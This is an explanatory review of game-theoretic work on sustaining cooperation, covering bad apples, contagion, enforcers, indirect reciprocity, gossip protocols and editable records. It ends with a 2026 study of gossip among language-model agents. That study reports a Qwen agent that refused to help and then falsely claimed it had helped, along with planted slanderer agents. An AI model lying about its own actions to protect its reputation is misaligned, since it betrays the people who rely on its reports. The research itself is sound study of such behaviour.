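In an anonymous group, a normal agent can always pass as one more agent who never complies. Deterring this requires cooperation to fall noticeably with each additional non-complier. But a group of 1,000 may easily have 5 non-compliers or 15, and cooperation can't fall noticeably with each one and still be high on average.

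Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) calculate this limit for agents who meet in random pairs in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, an earlier version of the work. With donation-game payoffs and a 1% chance that each agent is a non-complier, normal agents can earn at most 38% of the full cooperative payoff in a group of 1,000 and at most 4% in a group of 100,000, while the bound does not restrict their payoffs in a group of ten.

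A community might therefore do better by splitting into smaller groups. If agents use contagion strategies, a single non-complier eventually ruins cooperation for everyone. If the gains from trade are also proportional to group size, the best size is about one divided by the probability of a non-complier, or 100 agents in this case. Even at that size, a group has only a 37% chance of being free of non-compliers.

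Uncertainty about how many agents never comply matters more than the number itself. If everyone knew that exactly ten agents in the group never comply, the group would eventually detect an eleventh violator. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that the agents outside those ten could then cooperate.

Being able to recognize partners helps agents only a little. Each pair can then enforce the norm separately, but any two agents in a large group rarely meet, so this requires (1 − δ)N to be small. Without messages, cooperation still fails when (1 − δ)√N is large, because each round an agent learns only what its latest partner did. If partners can exchange lists of past offenders, it is enough for (1 − δ) log N to be small. In this model, unlike the one with the alarm, the agents together have enough information to identify every non-complier after a single round, but that information is scattered among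 them.

*Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that cooperation can fail in large groups even when agents know one another's identities and see everything. It fails if the distribution of non-compliers is smooth and their action is "population dominant", meaning that anyone who takes it earns more than the population average, by a margin that grows with the share of agents who do something else. The group then cannot punish a violator without hurting everybody else at least as much.

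Their examples show which sanctions avoid this problem. If members of a group can only send money to those who contribute to a public good, contributions collapse, because an agent that neither contributes nor pays still does better than average. If the group can fine non-contributors against their will, contributions are possible. In another example, helping a partner costs C and brings the partner B, but also brings every other agent X. Cooperation fails in large groups if X is greater than (B − C)/2. For example, if B is 3 and C is 1, it fails when X is greater than 1. When X is smaller, patient agents who can see everything can help one another and refuse to help those who never comply.

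This suggests that slowing down a shared data service with thousands of users is a poor deterrent, because it harms everyone alike. Refusing to swap answers with an offender is more promising, as long as the offender ends up worse off than the average agent.

### Contagion that tolerates noise

Under ordinary contagion strategies, cooperation collapses after the first error. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) study a more forgiving version. In a very large population, agents meet in random pairs, and each sees the other's record of past successes and failures. A joint task succeeds with probability p if both cooperate and always fails otherwise. After a failure, a cooperator becomes a defector only with some probability, which the group sets just high enough to deter cheating. Cooperators refuse to cooperate with defectors,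 and defectors never return to cooperating.

Scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1, and let g be the gain from defecting on a cooperator. If agents expect to stay in the population long enough, the share of cooperators settles at

μ = (1 + g)/2 + √(((1 + g)/2)² − g/p),

and the average payoff is μ², because a task can succeed only when two cooperators meet. No cooperation is possible if p is below 4g/(1 + g)².

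In the donation game with g = 0.5, if 10% of honest attempts fail, contagion yields 69% of the full cooperative payoff, while two agents who always deal with each other can reach 94%. Contagion still yields 56% at a failure rate of 11.1%, but nothing at any higher rate. Around that threshold, the fixed pair's payoff is only slightly lower than at 10%.

Contagion does worse because noise also harms agents it never hits directly. A cooperator that meets a defector always records a failure, which may turn it into a defector too. Fudenberg and Wolitzky consider a remedy in which agents can refuse to deal with a defector without recording a failure. Defection then no longer spreads, and the payoff in the example rises to 89%. Once again, the group does better when a sanction affects only the agent with the bad record.

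These figures assume that partners never settle for one stable outcome when another would be better for both. Without this assumption, a community can sometimes do as well as a fixed partnership, but only if two defectors who meet refuse to cooperate, even though both would gain from cooperating. Programs that can negotiate with each other might not follow that rule. The model also gives every agent a record that its partners can read, so the total amount of information grows with the population.

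### Specialized enforcers

A group can also assign punishment to a few of its members. This makes enforcement less decentralized, but an ordinary agent no longer has to predict whether enough others will join a sanction. But the enforcers need a reason to act, because punishing lowers their own payoffs.

In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a group of producers and one enforcer that benefits from the producers' cooperation. In what they call a one-time enforcer punishment equilibrium, the enforcer punishes a violator once, as harshly as it is willing to, and everyone cooperates again in the next round. If the enforcer fails to punish, all the producers stop cooperating for good, a threat that gives the enforcer a reason to punish rather than giving the producers a reason to cooperate.

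If the other producers also withdraw cooperation for a while when the enforcer punishes a violator, the enforcer will be willing to spend less on punishment. It will spend no more than future cooperation is worth to it, and the withdrawal lowers that value.

Suppose cooperation is worth 2 units a round to the enforcer and to each producer, δ is 0.9, and the violator loses 1.5 units for each unit the enforcer sacrifices to punish it. If cooperation resumes in the next round, the future is worth 18 units to the enforcer, so it will sacrifice up to 18 units, and the violator will lose up to 27. If all cooperation stops for two rounds first, the future is worth only 14.6 units to the enforcer, and the harshest punishment it will carry out takes 21.9 units from the violator. The violator loses another 3.4 units from the two rounds without cooperation, for a total of 25.3, so adding the stoppage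 weakens the overall threat.

In this example, the withdrawal would strengthen the threat only if each unit of the enforcer's effort harmed the violator by less than 1 unit. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove the corresponding result for their model. When enforcement is at least that effective, the group sustains the most cooperation by relying on the enforcer alone. When it is less effective, the best arrangement may combine the enforcer's punishment with a period in which the violator cooperates fully while the others hold back. If the group can exclude the violator without excluding anyone else, it should use exclusion to strengthen the threat instead.

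Accidental collapses are also less likely with enforcers than under contagion, because both a producer and the enforcer have to slip to cause one. If each slips 10% of the time, the risk falls from 10% to 1%.

The simplest version of the model assumes that everyone sees everything, including whether the enforcer punished violators. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that one-time enforcer punishment can still outperform pure contagion when agents see only their own interactions, if punishment is effective enough or the agents are patient enough. Enforcers still have to find out who broke the norm. The group also has to notice when an enforcer fails to act, but watching a few enforcers takes far less information than watching 100,000 agents.

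## When agents disagree about who has misbehaved

Refusing to deal with one offender does less damage than a general collapse of cooperation, but only if the other agents can tell a sanction from a violation. Suppose the ten agents consider refusing to swap with an innocent agent a violation. Agent 2 saw agent 7 exceed its limit and refuses to swap with it. Agent 4 did not see the overuse, so it looks to agent 4 as though agent 2 has turned away an innocent agent. If agent 4 then refuses to swap with agent 2, anyone who knows what agent 7 did will think agent 4 is the offender.

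Agent 2 can impose this sanction alone and has no doubt about the violation, but its own reputation depends on what the others happened to see. Theorists study this problem in models of indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others.

### Rules for judging others

The standard model is a one-sided donation game, in which one agent (the donor) decides whether to help another (the recipient). Other agents watch and rate the donor as good or bad. The donor uses an action rule to decide whom to help, and the observers use an assessment rule to rate the donor based on what they saw. Under the usual action rule, called the discriminator, the donor helps agents it considers good and refuses the rest.

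Four well-known assessment rules differ only in how they treat behaviour towards a bad recipient:

| Assessment rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

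Image scoring is the easiest norm to apply, because observers need to know only what the donor did. But an agent that punishes a bad agent loses its own good reputation. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) explains how this undermines cooperation. Agents that help everyone keep their good reputations, so they displace the agents that punish. Agents that help nobody then displace the agents that help everyone.

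Standing rules avoid this by excusing a justified refusal. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) describes the full version of standing, in which observers also consider the donor's previous reputation. A good donor stays good unless it refuses to help a good recipient, and a bad donor becomes good only by helping someone.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all 4,096 combinations of 16 action rules and 256 assessment rules for ones that sustain cooperation and resist invasion. They found eight, now called the leading eight and labelled L1 to L8. L1 uses standing, L3 simple standing and L6 stern judging. They assumed that all agents share one opinion of each agent, as if a central authority published the ratings, so nobody can mistake a justified refusal for a violation.

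### How one error spreads

Suppose agents 1 to 4 each keep their own ratings of everyone, including themselves. All the ratings start as good, and every agent watches every interaction and follows stern judging.

1. Agent 1 helps agent 2. Agent 4 misreads this as a refusal and marks agent 1 bad.
2. Agent 4 gets a chance to help agent 1 and refuses, as its rule requires. The other three still consider agent 1 good, so they mark agent 4 bad.
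3. Agent 2 refuses to help agent 4. Agents 1 and 3 approve, but agent 4 considers itself good and marks agent 2 bad.
4. Agent 3 helps agent 2. Agents 1 and 2 approve, but agent 4 sees help for a bad agent and marks agent 3 bad.

Agent 4 made one mistake. Everyone has applied the rule correctly since, but agent 4 now thinks badly of the other three agents, and they think badly of it. Any action that follows the rule will confirm these opinions, so only another error can end the split. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) illustrate the first two steps with three agents in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*.

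The damage would have been smaller if agent 4 had helped agent 2 straight after step 2, because everyone would then have marked agent 4 good again. Simple standing depends less on the order of events. Under that rule, agent 4 would have approved of agent 3's help in step 4 and would still be willing to help agent 3. Helping agent 3 would restore agent 4's good reputation. Agent 4 would also forgive agents 1 and 2 as soon as it saw each of them help anybody.

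Equations from Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, make it possible to work out how fast disagreement spreads in a large group. Suppose every agent is a discriminator that follows stern judging, and each judgment is wrong with probability e. In every round, each agent rates each of the others on one randomly chosen act. Let x be the share of ratings that are bad. A donor and an observer then disagree about the recipient with probability 2x(1 − x), and whenever they disagree, the observer disapproves of what the donor did. The share of bad ratings in the next round is therefore

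x′ = e + (1 − 2e) × 2x(1 − x).

While x is small, existing disagreement roughly doubles every round. With e = 0.02 and a group that starts with only good ratings, the share of bad ratings rises to 2%, 6%, 12%, 23%, 36%, 46% and then about 50%. At that point a rating is no more informative than a coin toss, and agents that never help anyone are rated as highly as everyone else. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find that stern judging leads to this outcome at any error rate above zero, even when all agents watch the same acts.

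### The leading eight with private opinions

Christian Hilbe and colleagues tested the leading eight strategies in simulations where agents form their own opinions, miss some interactions and misread others. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018) reports that the strategies no longer sustained cooperation as they had when agents shared opinions, and most did not evolve at all.

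*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of this kind with 50 agents. Each agent sees an interaction with probability 0.9 and misreads what it sees with probability 0.05. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. An agent can follow one of the leading eight, help everyone or help nobody, and agents tend to copy those with higher payoffs.

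When the available rule was L1, agents followed it 30% of the time, helped everyone 4% of the time and helped nobody 66% of the time, so cooperation could not have exceeded about 34%. L7 did slightly worse than L1, at 24%. With L3, L4, L5, L6 or L8, cooperation did not evolve. L2, known as consistent standing, was the only rule that agents followed more than half the time.

Disagreement explains part of this. In a population split equally among L1 agents, unconditional helpers and defectors, L1 agents considered one another bad 11.6% of the time, more than twice the error rate. But defectors rarely replaced L1 directly. Unconditional helpers usually replaced it first, and defectors then exploited the helpers.

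How well forgiveness works as a remedy depends on whether others can see it. Schmid and colleagues let L1 agents occasionally give a good rating where the rule called for a bad one. This raised the defectors' share from 66% to 79%, because an agent that privately forgives someone disagrees with those that have not. When agents instead occasionally helped someone they considered bad, the defectors' share rose only to 67%, and with L7 this kind of generosity slightly increased cooperation. Schmid and colleagues attribute the difference to generous acts becoming common knowledge while generous opinions stay private. The acts are not strictly common knowledge, since agents miss or misread some of them, but they do give observers something to agree on.

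### Judging from the donor's point of view

Under stern judging, an observer condemns a donor whenever the two disagree about the recipient. Radzvilavicius and colleagues consider observers who instead judge whether the donor acted correctly given the donor's own opinion of the recipient, which they call empathy. If agent 4 judged with empathy, it would accept agent 2's refusal to deal with agent 7 because agent 2 considers agent 7 bad.

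If observers take the donor's point of view with probability E, the spread of disagreement in the equation above is multiplied by 1 − E. With a 2% error rate, the share of bad ratings settles at 12.5% when E is one half and at 2% when E is 1, where errors still occur but no longer cause further disagreement.

In simulations with 100 agents, average cooperation rose from almost none to almost complete as E increased. Stern judging produced the most cooperation when E was high, but image scoring did best when observers used only their own opinions, because it ignores the recipient's reputation.

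Agents may stop judging this way if they copy whoever earns the most. Under stern judging, empathy evolves to a high level only if it starts above a threshold. Otherwise it disappears and defectors take over. Simple standing cannot sustain empathy in the long run. The model also assumes that observers know the donor's opinion of the recipient. If agents had to rely on what donors told them, a donor could excuse any refusal by claiming to consider the recipient bad.

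### Tolerating isolated bad reports

An observer can also avoid overreacting to a single act. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces the labels "good" and "bad" with a score from −5 to 5. An observer adds a point for each act it approves of, removes one for each act it disapproves of, and counts an agent as good if its score is zero or more. An agent with a high score can be misjudged several times before anyone refuses to help it.

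The table shows how much of the time agents followed each rule in simulations with the same costs, error rate and group size as before.

| Rule | Good or bad only | Scores from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30% | over 80% |
| L2 | 89% | over 80% |
| L7 | 24% | over 80% |
| L8 | does not evolve | almost 70% |
| L3 to L6 | do not evolve | defectors still dominate |

With scores, cooperation reached almost 90% under L1, L2 and L7, and it stayed above 80% when agents misread one act in ten. L3 to L6 still failed because they count it as good when one bad agent refuses to help another, so defectors can earn good reputations by refusing each other. A wide range of scores also makes mistakes slower to correct, so more detail is not always better. All the agents must use the same scale, so ten separate owners would have to agree on one.

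Michel-Mata and colleagues propose a simpler method, "look twice, forgive once", in which an observer looks at two of an agent's acts and rates the agent as bad only if both seem wrong. In the stern-judging calculation above, this squares the right-hand side of the equation. Even if half of all ratings start out bad, the share falls successively to 25%, 14%, 7%, 2% and 0.3%, and settles below 0.1%. Requiring both acts to seem right would instead raise the share of bad ratings, because each extra observation is another chance to see a mistake.

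When help gives the recipient five times what the helper gives up and 2% of judgments are wrong, Michel-Mata and colleagues report more than 99.8% cooperation once nearly everyone uses the tolerant method, under either image scoring or stern judging. That figure must count intended help, since 2% of attempts to help fail in their model. Cooperation is still above 97.5% when some agents judge by image scoring and others by stern judging, which is encouraging for agents whose owners have not agreed on a single assessment rule. But a few agents using the method cannot displace a population of defectors, because some defectors also get good ratings and receive help without returning it.

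Agents do not necessarily benefit from using more evidence. When the number of acts they looked at could evolve, it usually settled at the smallest available number above one. Better-informed agents rate one another more accurately, but they are more forgiving towards less-informed agents, which can then refuse occasionally without being punished.

### When simple standing is stable

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki mathematically analyze a very large population of discriminators who all see every interaction but make independent errors in judging it. Each discriminator may use any of 16 assessment rules. Only three rules can, under some conditions, resist displacement by a small group using a different rule: simple standing, shunning, and rating everyone as bad. Of these, only simple standing sustains much cooperation.

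When the error rate e is small, the cooperation rate under simple standing is about 1 − 2e, or 96% with 2% errors. Cooperation stays high because observers who disagree about a recipient can still agree that a donor who helped it is good. With 10% errors, simple standing is stable when the recipient gains three times what the donor gives up, but not when the recipient gains only 1.1 times or as much as 20 times that amount. If the gain is too large, agents that rate everyone as good can take over.

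This seems to contradict the simulations, in which simple standing (L3) failed completely. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to the criteria. They test whether an established rule can resist a few newcomers in a very large population, while the simulations measure how often small populations adopt the rule as chance and copying move them between rules. A rule that is hard to establish among defectors can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Owners who install the same rule in all their agents from the start avoid that difficulty, so the stability result is more relevant to them, provided they do not later switch to whichever rule gives the highest payoff. The result does not directly cover a group of only ten agents.

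### How much agreement is enough

Recent work has mostly refined the theory of shared reputations. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) characterizes all the rules that are stable when everyone shares the same ratings. Peña and colleagues also assume shared ratings and evaluate 1,048,576 combinations of action and assessment rules. They find that in the most stable cooperative systems, the behaviour rated as good is exactly what the action rule prescribes. When errors are rare, only L2 of the leading eight remains stable in every type of two-player dilemma they consider.

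L2 also did best in the simulations with private good-or-bad ratings, possibly for a related reason. Agents using L2 rate a good agent as bad for helping a bad one, which makes it harder for unconditional helpers, the main threat to L1, to take over. But neither of these newer papers tests whether its results hold under private disagreement.

The repairs above show that agents can sustain cooperation without a shared rating system. Their ratings still need to agree most of the time, because discriminators cannot single out defectors if ratings are random. But no agent has to know that the others agree with it. Agreement most of the time is a much weaker requirement than common knowledge of a violation, so this result counts against premise 4 of the sceptical argument.

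These models usually assume that agents make independent errors. If agents made the same mistakes, each would see the others' refusals as justified, so an error would be less likely to set off a chain of retaliation. Agents can also align their opinions by talking to one another. In a model by Cavaliere and colleagues (2024), as summarized by the University of Zurich, relying mainly on private information reduced polarization but limited cooperation, while combining past experience with friends' recommendations produced stable cooperation.

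The models also leave out joint sanctions, since each donor decides alone whether to help. Suppose a sanction against agent 7 needs six refusals from the other nine agents, and each refuses whenever its own rating of agent 7 is bad. If the ratings are independent coin tosses, the sanction takes effect about 25% of the time, whether or not agent 7 has done anything wrong. If each rating is right 98% of the time, the sanction almost always takes effect against a guilty agent and almost never against an innocent one. These results assume that agents refuse without considering whether enough others will join them.

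## Gossip, networks and records as substitutes for shared observation

Agents that judge one another privately can end up with ratings no better than chance. The obvious remedy is gossip, in which one agent tells others how a third behaved, so that they can act on violations they never saw. If agent 2 reports agent 7's overuse, agent 4 learns why agent 2 refused to swap with agent 7 and can refuse too. The models in this section mostly assume that agents report honestly as long as lying gains them nothing.

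### Reports that do not affect the reporter

The standard example from economics is secret price cutting. Several firms have agreed to keep prices high. Unlike the members of Green and Porter's cartel, each firm sees only its own sales and no shared market price, so one may suspect cheating while the others notice nothing. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) proves folk theorems for situations like this in which the players tell one another what they have observed.

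Aoyagi (2005) points out that in the first models of this kind, all players publish their reports at the same time. Everyone then has the same list and can respond to it as the cartel responds to the market price. An agent that reads a bad report about agent 7 knows that the others have read it too. Agents 2 and 7 did not have this assurance when they tested each other's answers in private.

The players also need a reason to report truthfully. According to Naghizadeh and Liu, Kandori and Matsushima's solution is to make each player's future payoff independent of its own reports. Agent 2's report may cost agent 7 something, but it never changes what agent 2 earns. Agent 2 then has no reason to lie, though it has no positive reason to tell the truth either. If the players' observations are correlated, the group can give them one. (The solution fails if a reporter can profit in some other way,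 such as demanding payment for its silence, as in Barron and Guo (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*.)

The theorem needs at least three players. The group punishes without waste by shifting payoff from the likely offender to another player. If the suspects are agents 2 and 7, the group can use only the other agents' reports, which must tend to differ depending on which of the two cheated. Pooling reports also reduces errors. If three agents test agent 7's answers and each test is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, provided the errors are independent.

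With only two agents, no third agent can receive what the offender loses, but delaying reports reduces the losses from mistaken punishments. Suppose agent 7 saves 1 unit by not checking an answer, and agent 2's test is wrong 10% of the time. If agent 2 reports every round, the penalty for a bad report must be at least 1.25 units to deter agent 7 from skipping the check, and an honest agent 7 loses an average of 0.125 units a round to false alarms. If agent 2 instead withholds its reports until the end of each two-round period, and agent 7 is penalized only when both are bad, the penalty must rise to at least 12.5 units. But an honest agent incurs it in only 1 of every 100 periods on average, so its average loss falls by half, to 0.0625 units a round.

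Agent 7 must not learn the first result early, because if that result were good, it could skip the second check without risk. Long delays are practical only for patient agents. With three rounds, the penalty is already 125 units, and future cooperation has to be worth at least that much.

### When agents see only their neighbours

In Kandori and Matsushima's model, every player hears every report. In a large system, an agent may be able to watch and message only a few others. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players who can observe and message only their neighbours in a network. A folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected if any one player is removed.

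Here are two networks of five agents:

```
   Ring (passes)          Bow tie (fails)

        1                  1       4
      /   \                | \   / |
     5     2               |   3   |
     |     |               | /   \ |
     4 --- 3               2       5
```

If any one agent drops out of the ring, the other four can still pass messages to one another. In the bow tie, agent 3 is the only connection between the two sides, so they cannot exchange messages if it drops out. This is true even though the bow tie has one more link than the ring and every agent in it has at least two neighbours.

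Suppose agent 1 in the bow tie breaks the norm. Agents 2 and 3 see it, but agents 4 and 5 can hear about it only from agent 3. If agent 3 keeps quiet or blames agent 2, agents 4 and 5 have no other source. Renault and Tomala had already shown that a folk theorem can fail on such networks for some payoffs, so a group with a bow tie may still enforce some norms. Benso proves that a folk theorem holds on every 2-connected network, provided the payoffs meet a technical condition.

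The proof uses a protocol that works roughly as follows in the ring:

1. Agent 1 breaks the norm. Agent 2 reports this to agent 3, and agent 5 reports it to agent 4.
2. Every message carries a new random number, which only the sender's neighbours receive.
3. An agent that catches a neighbour lying sends the number from the false message around the ring in the other direction.
4. An agent believes a report once it has heard it four times within seven rounds, unless the matching number has arrived from the other side by then.

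Suppose agent 3 falsely tells its neighbours that agent 2 broke the norm. Agent 2 knows the accusation is false, so it sends agent 3's number to agent 4 through agents 1 and 5. Agent 4 sees that the numbers match and ignores the accusation. Agents that aren't agent 3's neighbours cannot discredit an honest report this way, because they would have to guess the number.

When everyone has learned who the offender is, they all punish it for a fixed time. The punishers then receive a bonus that makes up for what they lost by punishing. An agent could invent a violation to get the bonus, which is one reason the protocol has to stop false reports.

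The protocol is slow. In the ring of five, the news may take 15 rounds to reach everyone, and the punishment starts in the next round. At δ = 0.9, a loss 16 rounds away counts for only 19% as much as an immediate one. In a ring of ten, the punishment starts 121 rounds after the violation and has practically no weight. Extra links would not shorten the delay, because the delay depends on the longest loop in the network. It would matter less if agents could exchange many messages between rounds of trade, but Benso's players send messages only once a round.

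By the time the punishment starts, every agent knows about the violation, knows that all the others know, and so on. Benso's result is therefore evidence against premise 5 of the sceptical argument, that private observation never yields common knowledge, but not against premise 4. The result depends on messages always arriving and on at most one agent deviating at a time, so the protocol could fail if agent 1 had an accomplice. Benso conjectures that handling two simultaneous deviators would take a 4-connected network, which in a group of five means a link between every pair.

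### Passing on lists of offenders

When agents in a large population keep changing partners, they have no fixed neighbours to rely on. If a few agents never comply, the group has to punish offenders individually, so it needs to know who the offenders are. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) explains why agents need messages for this even if they recognize their partners.

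Without messages, an agent can pass on information only through its actions, and a choice between cooperating and defecting conveys only one bit a round. Information about N agents takes roughly N bits, so if (1 − δ)N is large, it arrives too late for the punishment to matter. With the donation-game payoffs from earlier sections, δ = 0.9 and a 1% chance that any given agent never complies, an inequality in the proof limits the other agents' average cooperation to about 42% in a group of 100,000 and 13% in a group of a million.

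If partners can talk before they act, each can keep a blacklist of agents that have defected and share it at every meeting. The number of agents that know about a defection can then double each round, so the news could reach 100,000 agents in as few as 17 rounds. At δ = 0.99, a loss 17 rounds away counts 84% as much as an immediate one. Because news can spread this fast, cooperation with lists requires only that (1 − δ) log N be small.

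Cooperation fails in large groups unless each message is long enough to hold a yes-or-no entry on a substantial share of the population. For 100,000 agents, a complete list takes 12.5 kilobytes, which is far more than people could recite to each other but easy for programs to exchange.

The simple blacklist rule is only an approximate equilibrium, for two reasons. First, an agent that refuses to cooperate with an offender may itself be blacklisted. The group can prevent this by listing only agents that defect on a partner who cooperates.

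The second problem is harder and brings back beliefs about beliefs. By bad luck, an agent may come to think that hardly anyone else is willing to cooperate, and it should then stop cooperating too. Other agents then have to consider whether their partners have reached that conclusion, whether their partners think that they have, and so on. Cooperation can break down this way even if nobody actually thinks that so few are willing. Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this with a more complicated rule, under which agents cooperate only after learning from messages that enough of the others are willing, and the group excuses an agent that defects because it failed to learn this. To keep agents honest in their messages, Sugaya and Wolitzky use the same solution as Kandori and Matsushima.

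### Records that agents edit themselves

Instead of relying on a blacklist kept by others, each agent could carry its own record and show it to new partners. This would be simpler, but it can fail badly if the agent chooses what to include. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024), each interaction produces a signal about an agent's behaviour, such as a customer review, which the agent can keep or erase but not forge. Partners see the remaining signals, but not how many interactions the agent has had or when they took place.

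Pei proves that agents who can erase signals from their records almost never cooperate if they live long enough, however patient they are. Such an agent can always erase its latest signal and continue with the record it had before, so its prospects never get worse. It will cooperate only if doing so improves its prospects enough to make up for what it gives up.

In the donation game with δ = 0.9 and accurate signals, the agent's future is worth between 0 and 30 units, where 30 is the value of receiving 3 units every round forever. The agent gives up 1 unit to help, so helping must raise the value of its future by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11 units. The value can rise by that much at most 27 times, so an agent that lives for 1,000 rounds has a reason to help in less than 3% of them.

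Greater patience raises this limit but doesn't sustain cooperation. Once an agent's record is as good as it can get, the agent has nothing left to gain by helping, so it stops. In a population of long-lived agents, either most have reached that point or the rest rarely cooperate.

Agents with medium lifespans can do somewhat better. In Pei's example, newcomers cooperate until they have one good signal, then defect against everyone and benefit from the cooperation of later newcomers. This works only if agents give up less by cooperating with a partner who defects than with one who cooperates. In the donation game they give up the same amount either way, and Pei shows that no cooperation then survives small private variations in payoffs.

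Real review sites have a similar problem. Pei cites Nosko and Tadelis's finding that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found that far more buyers were dissatisfied. Among the ten agents, signed receipts would be of little use if agent 7 kept the receipts for its own traffic and could discard the bad ones. The agents that dealt with agent 7 should keep them, or the service should at least publish how many receipts it has issued to each agent, so that others could tell if any were missing.

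### A gossip system for language models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests gossip among agents run by language models. In its system, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), an agent's partners write its record. The main experiment is a donation game with nine agents, in which a donor who helps gives up 1 unit and the recipient gains 5. One pair plays in each of 36 rounds, so every pair meets once and each agent has four chances to help. Each agent's instructions describe it as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, set δ at 0.99 and say that the game continues indefinitely.

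Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message to the whole group. Every message stays in a log that all the agents can read. This makes each message a public signal, and Zhu and colleagues classify the set-up as imperfect public monitoring. Because the recipient may misreport the donor's action, the group shares knowledge of the accusation but not of the violation.

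Zhu and colleagues first work out what self-interested agents should do:

- If the game has a known last round, agents never help, even if everyone sees everything.
- If the game is endless and monitoring is private, agents never help.
- If the game is endless and everyone sees everything, helping can be an equilibrium when δ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here.
- If the game is endless and recipients report publicly, the same threshold applies.

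The threshold arises because agents alternate roles. A donor that helps loses c now, gains b in its next turn, loses c again, and so on, for a total of (δb − c)/(1 − δ²). This is at least zero when δ is at least c/b. Never helping remains an equilibrium in all four cases.

The proof for public reports has a gap. Under its rule, donors refuse to help anyone who has ever been reported for refusing, and recipients report every refusal. A donor that punishes an offender therefore gets a bad report itself, as under image scoring, and would do better to help. Excusing refusals to help offenders, as simple standing does, would close the gap.

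The experiment tested eight models with five random seeds each. All eight date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than today's best. The table shows how often donors helped. Zhu and colleagues class the last four as reasoning models, which are built to work through a problem before answering.

| Model | No messages | Messages in five tones | Donors report too | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
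|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 26% | 47% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 10% | 81% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 22% | 3% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 19% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 20% | 99% |

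The reasoning models never helped without messages, but cooperation ranged from 60% to 100% across the eight models with messages. The lower figures are imprecise, with standard errors of 22 percentage points for Gemini and 24 for Qwen, but the overall effect of messages is far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the models responded to incentives. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning model helped 80% of the time at δ = 0.5 but never at δ = 0.1, which is below the threshold. o4-mini's rate fell from 97% to 1%. With a known last round, no reasoning model helped more than 2% of the time, even with messages. GPT-4o Mini helped 96% of the time in that case and 100% of the time at δ = 0.1, so its cooperation is poor evidence that the threat of a bad reputation was working.

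The effect was less consistent in other games. In a version where both partners choose at once, cooperation with messages ranged from 17% for LLaMA to 100% for DeepSeek's reasoning model. In a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% with DeepSeek's reasoning model, but only from 82% to 83% with o4-mini. In an investment game, Kimi's agents invested nothing with or without gossip.

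Sanctions are also easy to impose in these games, because a donor that refuses to help an offender saves 1 unit and doesn't need anyone else to join in. The experiments therefore don't test joint sanctions.

### Defectors, slanderers and unreliable messages

Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that never helped and never posted a message. The other agents helped it less and less as bad reports about it accumulated. In a harder test, two attackers praised each other, falsely criticized everyone else and never helped. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. They could compare the accusations with their own experience and with messages from other agents, and there were many honest reporters to contradict the two attackers.

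Ordinary agents sometimes posted false messages too. One Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused, and one Qwen agent condemned a donor that had helped. In the game where both partners choose at once, agents often did not criticize defections. Reasoning models used a negative tone in 42.6% of their messages about defections, and the other models in 38.2%.

Letting donors post their own accounts of what they did affected models very differently. DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini kept helping and were honest in at least 97% of their reports. Qwen's agents stopped helping entirely and reported truthfully only 36% of the time. One reasoned that a first-round refusal would go unpunished because nobody had a track record yet, so it refused and claimed to have helped. Cooperation also collapsed with LLaMA and Kimi, although recipients could still contradict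 a donor's account.

### How much the wording matters

To test whether the agents need full sentences, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When the instructions didn't define the digits, cooperation averaged 43% across the eight models, compared with 86% with full messages and less than 6% with no messages. One o4-mini donor refused to help because, without an agreed meaning for the digits, it saw no reason to expect that helping would improve its reputation. When the instructions defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning, average cooperation rose to 77%.

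Everyone saw the same digits in both versions, so most models needed a shared understanding of what the public signal meant as well as the signal itself. That understanding is about the norm and the sanction, not any particular violation. Full messages may do well partly because the models already have it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn from their training text what praise and criticism mean and how people treat someone with a bad reputation.

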